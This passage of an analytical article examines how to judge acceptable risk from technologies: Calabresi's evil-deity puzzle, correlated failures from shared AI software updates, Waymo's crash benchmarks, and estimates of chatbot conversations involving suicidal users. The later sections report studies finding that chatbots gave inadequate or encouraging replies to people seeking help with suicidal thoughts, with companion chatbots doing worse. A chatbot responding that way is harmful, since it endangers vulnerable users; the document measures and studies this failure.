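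In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) reran the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. People still put the risks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies, and the same two factors explained the ratings, though dread had become more influential. In 1978, people had accepted somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial (correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two halves of the sample), but the new study found no such relationship. This time, people also judged the present risk acceptable in two thirds of cases.

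Cars were an exception. The participants who had scored risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer on average, and those who had scored benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. These averages are noisy, as the first group also wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. Even so, many people say they do not accept road deaths when asked, which weakens the defense of an AI system on the grounds that society accepts them.

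### Calabresi's gift

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to put a related puzzle to his first-year students. An evil deity offers the country any gift it likes, so long as the gift makes life more pleasant and does not save lives. In return, 1,000 young people picked at random by the deity will die horribly each year. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which he said killed some 55,000 Americans a year. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints his description of the puzzle from a 1985 book.

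The puzzle shows that people will reject a death toll offered openly as a bargain, even when it is much smaller than one they already live with. A society's death toll from a technology is therefore poor evidence that anyone judged that toll acceptable. Americans took up the car gradually, starting when there were too few cars to kill many people, and no one had to approve the eventual toll in advance.

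It doesn't follow that road deaths are acceptable, or that the students were irrational. The deity demands a fixed number of deaths, whereas engineers and legislators can make roads safer. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, puts American road deaths in 2024 at 39,254, well below Calabresi's figure. Drivers, unlike the deity's victims, have some control over their own risk, although 7,080 of the people killed in 2024 were pedestrians. Cars also save lives by carrying patients to hospital, but Calabresi later let the deity's gift save lives too, which removes only that difference. Finally, the students had nothing to lose by refusing, whereas giving up cars now would strand millions of people who have arranged their lives around them.

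A numerical standard can also miss what the students objected to, which was probably not the death rate. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Starr's proposal that nuclear power should expose people to no more than the risks of routine living, which he put at about 100 deaths per million people a year. The deity's 1,000 victims would be about 3 per million of today's American population, so the gift would easily meet that standard, though it would fail the much stricter design target that Starr also proposed. American roads, at about 115 deaths per million, would narrowly exceed the limit of 100.

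### Should experts correct the public?

Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, in *Risk Within Reason*, argue that society manages risk badly because it follows such reactions. It worries too much about improbable but vivid dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and about new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate. It does too little about cars and diet. If a government can spend $100 million on road junctions and save 50 people, or on a more frightening hazard and save 5, choosing the second means 45 more people die. On this view, officials should inform the public where they can and otherwise aim to save the most lives.

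Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, assumes that regulators need to understand how people think about risk, because well-meant policies may otherwise fail. Many risk perception researchers go further and say that lay judgments contain values that a death count leaves out. For example, someone may object more to a factory's fumes than to the dangers of her own motorcycle without misjudging either risk, because she thinks others have no right to endanger her for their profit.

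Separating beliefs about facts from views about what matters makes the dispute easier to handle. How many people a reactor accident would kill is a factual question, and an expert who knows more should correct a wrong answer, but toxicologists and software engineers have no special authority on whether an imposed death is worse than a chosen one. Dread is difficult because it mixes the two. It may express a reasonable objection to catastrophe, or it may just come from having seen a disaster on the news. One way to find out is to give people better estimates and see whether they still object.

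Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr himself held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and society then decides what to accept. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of making that decision themselves. The criticism is partly fair when a developer sets its own risk threshold, though experts cannot avoid value judgments entirely. Even choosing to report deaths per year, rather than deaths among people who never agreed to the risk, favours one side of the argument.

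### Equal averages, different tails

An average can also hide how the deaths are distributed. Two AI systems might each serve 10 million people and expose every user to a one-in-a-million chance of death a year. In the first system, errors affect users independently. In the second, everyone depends on a yearly software update, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that kills 1 in 1,000 users.

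| | Independent errors | Shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's annual risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of yearly deaths | 3.2 | 316 |
| Chance of 1,000 or more deaths in a year | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most likely record after ten years | about 100 deaths | no deaths |

The difference comes from correlation. For n users who each face a risk p, where ρ is the correlation between any two users' outcomes, the variance of the number of deaths is

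np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When errors are independent, ρ is zero. The shared update raises ρ to only about 0.001, but because n is 10 million, the bracketed term grows to about 10,000 and the standard deviation becomes about 100 times as large. When one system serves everybody, a correlation too weak to notice between any two people can therefore account for most of the variation in the total.

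The shared update has a 99 percent chance of causing no deaths in ten years, so a regulator who compared the two records would almost certainly prefer it. The regulator would be wrong to call it safer. If the chance of a fatal fault were 1 in 100 each year, expected deaths would be 100 a year, but there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without a death.

In some fields, accident sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would imply. In a common model, the chance that an event exceeds size x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest size and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.2, only about one event in 4,000 is more than 1,000 times the minimum size, but those events account for a quarter of all expected harm. A sample of 400 past events has a 90 percent chance of including none this large, so an analyst who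 relies on it will usually underestimate the average harm per event.

Two systems can have the same expected number of deaths, say ten, even if one causes scattered deaths and the other could kill 10,000 people at once through a shared update. People who want policy to save the most lives may consider these risks equal. Others would spend more to prevent the disaster, because 10,000 deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals and destroy communities in a way that scattered deaths do not. But even someone who cares only about the expected number has a reason to be more cautious about the shared update, because ten years of experience can confirm the first system's average but can hardly test the second's. Road crashes are mostly independent of each other, so they are a poor comparison for software that could fail everywhere on the same day.

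### Borrowing a limit or a set of rules

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites the American aviation regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. But if a billion people each used a chatbot for an hour a week, the same limit per hour of use would permit about one catastrophe every week. Anyone who borrows a rate from another industry should first convert it into the total harm it would allow.

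In aviation the regulator sets the limit, not the airlines or manufacturers. According to the same framework, no AI developer had explicitly stated a tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy named dangerous capabilities without stating how much risk the company would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists setting criteria for acceptable risk among the field's unsolved problems.

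The test for adopting an industry's rules, and not just its numbers, is whether the rules would work on the new product. Rules for medicines depend on the pill a patient buys being the same as the one in the trial. If a company changes its chatbot every month, a trial of January's version may reveal little about June's, so a regulator using those rules would have to decide which changes require a new trial.

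## Are driverless cars safer, and safer than whom?

Among AI systems that can injure people, driverless cars have the best comparison data. American police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, and states estimate how far people drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage and reports its crashes to NHTSA.

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than Waymo's human benchmark predicts for the same distance, 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury, and 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. That is about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. The counts include crashes that another driver caused.

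Three is a small number, and luck could have made it lower or higher. By a standard calculation, it is consistent with a true rate of 1 to 15 percent of the benchmark. Even at the top of that range, Waymo's cars would have 85 percent fewer serious crashes than the human drivers in the benchmark. So whether those are the right drivers to compare with is a bigger concern than chance.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

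Waymo's researchers calculate human crash rates from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, where human drivers crash less. They divide the number of these vehicles in crashes of a given severity by the total miles such vehicles drove on those streets. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them. They don't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are on those two measures.

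A county average would still mislead if Waymo's cars spent most of their time in the county's busiest parts. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, dealt with this by dividing each county into cells of a little over one square kilometre and weighting each cell's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there:

benchmark = Σ (Waymo's miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

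Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people do a fifth of their driving downtown, the county average is 2.8. If Waymo does four fifths of its driving there, the human benchmark for Waymo is 5.2.

The benchmark for a driverless car company is the crash rate expected of people driving in the same places, so it changes as the company expands. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and its benchmark started below the county average. The service then spread to the north-east of the city, where people crash more. For all of Waymo's San Francisco mileage up to June 2024, Chen and colleagues put the benchmark at 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 5.86 for the county. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of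 Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift as a rise to over 30 percent above the county rate. Comparing Waymo with the county average would therefore have overstated its relative safety at first and understated it later.

### How much the choice of drivers matters

Waymo's crash rates are so low that even a large change to the benchmark often changes the percentage reduction only slightly. If its rate of serious crashes is 5 percent of the benchmark, halving the benchmark raises that to 10 percent, and "95 percent fewer" becomes "90 percent fewer". The table gives other examples, calculated from published figures. Every row covers crashes with any injury except the last, which covers insurance claims.

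| Change to the benchmark | Reduction before | Reduction after |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: Los Angeles's human crash rate instead of San Francisco's | 90% | 73% |
| San Francisco: county average instead of Waymo's mix of streets | 90% | about 86% |
| All cities: no correction for unreported injury crashes | 82% | about 74% |
| All cities: a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver | 82% | about 73% |
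| Four counties to September 2025: Waymo's places and hours instead of the overall average | about 69–75% | 82% |
| Injury claims over 25 million miles: only cars from 2018–2021 | 92% | 90% |

The choice of city makes one of the largest differences to how much safer Waymo's cars appear than human drivers. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while human drivers have 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 65 percent lower in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ.

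A national average hides even larger differences. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reported that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. The national rate is about three times Boston's and a third of Memphis's. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reported that most of the 50 largest urban areas had lower fatal crash rates than the country as a whole. Comparing a city robotaxi with the national rate would therefore tend to make it look safer than a comparison with local drivers would. But the national rate also includes freeways, whose fatal crash rate is less than half that of surface streets, and this lowers the benchmark and makes the robotaxi look less safe.

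Waymo's main benchmark does not account for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues filled this gap with commercial traffic data in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. The share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo as for people. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as drivers overall. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles.

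Comparing driverless cars with humans who drive at the same hours shows how well the cars handle the conditions they face, but it may be the wrong way to compare them with the drivers they replace. Crash rates are high at 2 a.m. partly because some drivers are drunk or exhausted. Someone who leaves a bar and calls a Waymo might otherwise have driven home drunk, or might have called a taxi with a sober driver. Waymo has found no public data that would give crash rates for taxi and ride-hail drivers at every level of severity. Cruise, which ran a rival robotaxi service, used a benchmark from 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving. But at the rate for human drivers in San Francisco, we would expect only about two serious crashes over that distance, too few to estimate their rate reliably.

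Some people think a driverless car should have to be safer than a good driver, not just safer than an average that includes drunk drivers. In 2021 Noah Goodall estimated the crash rate of a "model driver" who is "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious". He used studies that recorded ordinary people driving to work out how much riskier driving is overall than when the driver is in this state. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, report that his model driver crashes at two thirds of the average rate. Compared with that driver instead of the average, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would be 92 percent rather than 95.

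Two thirds may be too high for serious crashes, because alcohol is a factor in a larger share of the worst ones. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) cites figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. But even if model drivers had only a third of the average rate of serious crashes, Waymo's cars would still have about 84 percent fewer.

In *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), Waymo compared its software with an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the hazard. The software avoided more collisions than this driver in simulated tests. Nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so Waymo cannot turn the comparison into a crash rate.

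The figures for newer cars come from the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. Cars from 2018 to 2021 tend to have better safety features, and the claims data imply that these cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car. Their owners may also drive differently, so the cars themselves may not account for the whole gap.

### A careful and competent driver

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a parked SUV and had only minor injuries. Waymo presented the crash as evidence that its software makes driving safer, and its defenders argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. In Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an advocate of driverless cars with no stake in Waymo accepts that this is almost certainly true.

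The argument assumes that the human driver would have approached the school at the same speed. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, would instead compare the car with a "careful and competent" driver, who slows down near a school at drop-off time before any child runs out. If the Waymo car did not slow down in this way, the crash is a failure by Koopman's benchmark, even though it is a success when compared with the human driver in the argument.

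No one has measured how often careful and competent drivers crash, so Koopman's benchmark can't go in the table. It is a way of judging a particular incident, and critics worry that people will apply it with hindsight, since after any crash someone can say that a more careful driver would have gone slower. The essay in Changing Lanes replies that the double-parked cars, crossing guard and visible children in Santa Monica were obvious warning signs beforehand. Pilots and doctors also have to meet professional standards that leave room for judgment.

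A harder objection to a stricter standard is that if regulators hold back cars that are safer than the average driver until they match a professional, drunk and distracted people will drive more of the miles. But the same reasoning would justify releasing any car that is safer than the average driver overall, even if it is dangerous around children. The essay proposes that regulators set strict rules in advance for school zones and similar places, and promise not to automatically treat a bad outcome elsewhere as a fault. This seems sensible, because a fleet could have 95 percent fewer serious crashes overall and still be more dangerous than human drivers near schools, where it drives few of its miles.

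### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Some studies have made driverless cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are by confusing crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone has the same record as either driver, but it looks twice as dangerous if we compare its one crash per 100 miles with the combined rate of 0.5.

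National statistics make it easy to use the wrong human benchmark, because agencies usually publish the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles that crashed. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and only the second figure is comparable with a company's fleet record. Scanlon and colleagues list six studies published between 2015 and 2024 that used human benchmarks in the wrong unit. Correcting the error raises the human rate, which favors Waymo, the researchers' employer, but the arithmetic is sound.

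Counting deaths causes a similar mismatch, because a crash that kills one person can involve two or three vehicles. A company that counts its cars in fatal crashes should compare that number with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes, not the number of people killed.

### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Kalra and Paddock, writing for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The minimum distance comes from the 3/n rule for records without any harm, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the chance of a death is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the distance needed for 95 percent confidence:

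(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the same rate.

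The national rate in 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles, but Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Its published count includes only three crashes that caused serious injury or worse, so at most three of those were fatal.

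At the 2024 national rate, we would expect about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's mileage. A fleet with that rate would have no deaths about 4 percent of the time and at most one about 16 percent of the time, so a single death would make the record inconclusive. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets, and it is in the wrong unit. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

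A company whose driverless cars have a good record on less severe crashes may still have a bad record on fatal ones, because the mix of crash types is different. On the freeways that Scanlon and colleagues studied, pedestrians were involved in 1 percent or less of police-reported crashes but 9 to 21 percent of fatal ones.

Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would be on the same city streets, though they haven't yet driven enough miles to prove it. The most common fatal crashes on these streets involve pedestrians, vehicles crossing at intersections, or a single vehicle. Waymo's cars have 93, 96 and 97 percent fewer injury crashes of these types, respectively. They have only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, but rear-end crashes are a smaller share of fatal ones.

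We should be less confident about freeways, where rear-end crashes account for a larger share of deaths. Human drivers also have fewer fatal crashes per mile there, so any improvement takes more miles to detect. Even if driverless cars had 75 percent fewer fatal crashes on freeways, it would take between 0.7 and 1.9 billion miles to show this, depending on the city.

All these calculations assume that the crash rate stays the same from mile to mile. Waymo's total combines several generations of software and hardware, so it may not describe the cars now on the road. It would also be of little use for predicting a rare fault in a shared software update.

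### Rules for a fair comparison

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations for studies that compare automated cars with a benchmark. Its authors came from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, Swiss Re, several universities and other companies, so Waymo did not write the recommendations alone.

The checklist requires researchers to account for differences in what counts as a crash. Companies must report any contact that causes damage, while people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. In one set of Waymo's crashes, 48 percent changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Comparing the whole set with police-reported human crashes would be unfair to Waymo. Even a seemingly objective measure, such as whether a car was towed, can mislead, because a light knock may disable a driverless car's sensors.

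Researchers must also use the same units for automated cars and human drivers, report uncertainty and ask a specific question. "Is it safer than human drivers?" is too vague because it doesn't specify which crashes, drivers or places. When in doubt, researchers should make the choice less favourable to the automated car. If they use data on minor crashes to draw conclusions about serious ones, they must explain their reasoning.

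The checklist also recommends giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because miles per crash can make unequal improvements look equal. If one fleet goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000, both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles. But the first fleet has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark, and the second has 50 percent fewer.

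The checklist requires matching the units but only recommends matching the places, roads and hours. This is understandable, since the data often don't exist, but it seems too lenient. Comparing against drivers from the wrong city can change a result as much as many of the errors the checklist forbids.

An evaluator could follow every rule and still report only the comparisons that came out well. As mileage grows, a company can divide its record by city, road, crash type and period, and some of those divisions will look good by chance. In their 2026 paper, Scanlon and colleagues propose that companies and other evaluators publish their benchmarks before their results, ideally before the cars have driven many miles. The evaluators would name the data, crash types and adjustments they plan to use, estimate how many miles they will need, and specify the period they will study, whether that is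 the whole record, the latest stretch of driving or one software version.

Waymo's researchers published human rates of fatal crashes for 50 urban areas before reporting any result for deaths, so outsiders can object to a benchmark before they know whom it favours. But Waymo's own staff already know about its crashes, and a company that publishes many benchmarks can still choose which one to emphasise later. Publishing benchmarks first would be a stronger safeguard if companies also named their main comparison in advance.

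### What critics say about Waymo's figures

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies behind these benchmarks, and Waymo safety researcher John Scanlon is the first author of many. Critics want more independent evaluations, according to a July 2026 Quartz summary of a Los Angeles Times report. They also point out that severe crashes are few and that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

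Waymo replies that several of the papers have been peer reviewed and that anyone can download its crash list and its mileage for each small area. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations and try other benchmarks. They still depend on Waymo for the mileage, so an audit of that figure would be more useful than another analysis of the same files. The complaint about urban roads is correct, but it only limits how far we can generalise. Waymo's benchmark comes from the same counties where its cars drive, which get little snow, so the comparison doesn't measure safety on icy rural roads.

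Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82 percent, so empty cars probably explain little of the drop in injury crashes.

Cheap robotaxis could also lead people to travel more. The effect on crashes depends on how many robotaxi miles replace human driving. Waymo's cars have about 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as the human benchmark, so they reduce total injury crashes as long as more than about 18 percent of their miles replace human driving. A trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk may add to the danger even if the car is far safer than a human driver. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80 percent before its cars caused a net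 increase in crashes, but total driving is the wrong measure because it doesn't show which trips the cars replace.

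## How should deaths and self-harm linked to chatbots be counted?

Waymo can calculate its crash rate because it records both its crashes and the miles its cars drive. Nobody has equivalent figures for chatbots and suicide. Outsiders know little about how many people at risk use chatbots, and even the companies don't know how many deaths their products have caused or prevented.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. This is the best available figure for exposure.

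OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change such figures a lot. Software that catches most of the real cases will also raise some false alarms. Suppose 0.1 percent of users show real signs in a week and the software catches 80 percent of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 0.15 percent of users in total, and almost half of those will be false alarms.

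A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are at risk over a year. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people had these conversations every week, to more than 60 million, if different people had them each week.

### Altman's 1,500 people a week

Altman had made a rough estimate of deaths a few weeks earlier, in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10 percent of the world talks to ChatGPT. He concluded that about 1,500 people a week talk to it and still take their own lives. "They probably talked about it," he said. "We probably didn't save their lives." Fortune (2025), in its account of the interview, cited the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year. With that figure, the same calculation gives about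 1,400 a week.

Altman estimated 1,400 suicides a week by multiplying two round numbers. That is how many we would expect if ChatGPT had no effect and its users were otherwise typical of the world's population, so it can't be evidence that ChatGPT is harmful or harmless. If using ChatGPT raised or lowered a person's risk by 10 percent, the expected number would be 1,540 or 1,260 a week, which is about 7,300 more or fewer deaths a year. Nobody counts how many users die by suicide, so nobody knows which of these numbers is closest. Altman also had no data on how many of these people mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

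The publicly known cases don't help much. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counted 11 suicides linked to chatbots since March 2023. By Altman's arithmetic, more ChatGPT users than that die by suicide every day. A defender of the product might call 11 deaths negligible beside the background rate, and a critic might say that 1,400 people a week die by suicide after using it, but neither figure measures ChatGPT's effect on suicide.

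### Comparing users with other people

To measure the effect of chatbots, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar people without them. The simplest approach is to compare users with non-users. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 and found that daily AI users had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. But the survey was done only once, so it couldn't show whether AI use led to depression or depression led to more AI use. There is some evidence for the second explanation. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed people over time, in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

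What people use AI for also matters. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found that overall AI use was not associated with depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms, while those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. Comparing all users with all non-users would average these groups together.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence, if they stay in the study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and sought to survey them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. However, only 439 people completed the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no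 correction can fully replace the missing answers, especially if the people doing worst were the least likely to reply.

People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid them to give up AI for either two weeks or one day, and the longer break had the effects in the title. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to people who confide in it.

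*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a purpose-built well-being app on students at several institutions. Loneliness fell during the semester in both the app group and the control group, but it fell faster in the app group. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole fall. The two trials are compatible, because the app encouraged students to do things like express gratitude to other people, whereas ChatGPT may have taken up time that its users would have spent with others.

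None of these studies measures the effect of chatbots on suicide. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no prospective research, which follows users over time, on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk. Such research is difficult because suicide is rare. At the world's average rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, a trial would have to follow more than half a million people for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of risk. Detecting a 10 percent increase would take about 37 million people. A trial could be smaller if it recruited people at high risk, but trials of mental health chatbots tend to exclude them.

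OpenAI has enough users to compare suicides under two models in a randomized experiment. When it introduces a new model, it could switch a random half of its users to that model four weeks before the rest. If it could match every account to death records, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percent in suicides between the two groups. In practice, privacy rules, missing consent and patchy records would make the sample much smaller. The comparison would also show only whether one model was safer than the other, but it would still provide better evidence than a tally of news reports.

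### Two opposite headlines from one estimate

Another approach is to count bad responses instead of deaths, since they are much more common. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a template for the analyst to fill in: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The subject and opportunity define the exposure, so the analyst has to choose a denominator before counting any harm.

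In their case study, the subject is conversations between Americans and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. This definition of harm is broad enough that a bland reply to someone in distress could count the same as active encouragement. The researchers don't estimate how many people came to harm as a result of such replies.

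They found no complete count of such conversations, so they built an estimate from published figures. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled the number up to include rival chatbots, and kept the roughly 18 percent who are in the United States. That gave about 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then calculated, for each week:

inadequate responses = weekly users × 0.0015 × share of responses that are inadequate

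The 0.0015 is OpenAI's 0.15 percent written as a decimal. The last factor also comes from OpenAI, from its tests of how often its models respond badly to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues put the share of inadequate responses at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
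| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Inadequate responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | up 67% |
| Inadequate responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | down 44% |

One newspaper could correctly report from the estimate that the number of times chatbots failed suicidal users rose 67 percent in 2025, and another that the rate of failure fell 44 percent. The total is more useful to a crisis service that wants to know how many people are getting poor responses, while the rate better shows whether the safeguards improved.

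The yearly totals also don't show a large change during 2025. The same inputs give about 31,000 inadequate responses a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. A third newspaper could therefore report that the weekly total fell slightly in two years, although the number of users grew sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

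### What the estimate assumes

The share of inadequate responses is the weakest input. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The true totals could be far below 2.4 and 4 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the percentage changes would be the same. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute numbers.

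But a bias cancels out only if it stays constant. Going from 60 percent to 8 percent is a fall of 87 percent, while clinicians found that OpenAI's updated GPT-5 gave only 52 percent fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. A 52 percent fall from 60 percent would leave 29 percent of responses inadequate. The weekly total for December 2025 would then be about 105,000, more than three times the figure for January 2024, and the third newspaper's headline would be wrong.

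The researchers also applied OpenAI's late-2025 figure of 0.15 percent to the whole two years, though people may have become more willing to confide in chatbots over that time. If the true share in 2024 was 0.10 percent, inadequate responses rose by 150 percent instead of 67 percent, but the rate per conversation would be unaffected.

Finally, they assumed that other chatbots have the same kinds of users as ChatGPT and improved as quickly. By May 2026, Google had published no comparable data for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues report that companion chatbots, which companies design to form emotional bonds with users, tend to do worse than general-purpose chatbots in simulated crises with teenagers. ChatGPT's improvement may therefore be a poor guide to the services that some of the most vulnerable users prefer.

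Mengesha and colleagues classify a harm as "Mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling, and as "Escalating" if both are rising. To allow for error, they assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from these ranges, which gave a weight of 58.6 percent to Mitigating, 9.8 percent to Escalating and 31.6 percent to "Unclassifiable", the category for trends too uncertain to classify.

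These weights look more precise than they are, because the error ranges are rough guesses. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the inadequate share. If they overestimated the number of users by half, both counts would be too high by half and the rate per conversation would not change. The Mitigating verdict therefore depends mostly on whether OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations. The verdict is probably right about the direction, because OpenAI separately estimated that its updates had cut inadequate responses in recent real use by 65 percent. That estimate also comes from the company, however.

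### Which cases reach the news

Mengesha and colleagues also searched two public databases of AI incidents, which rely mainly on news reports. In the OECD's database, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The database groups articles published within four days of each other, so it may record a death as a new incident when the family sues months later.

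The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit reports, had 12 matching entries for 2025 that represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these harms came from two broad reports, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The number of harms the press recorded in 2025 could therefore be a handful or a hundred thousand, depending on how we count.

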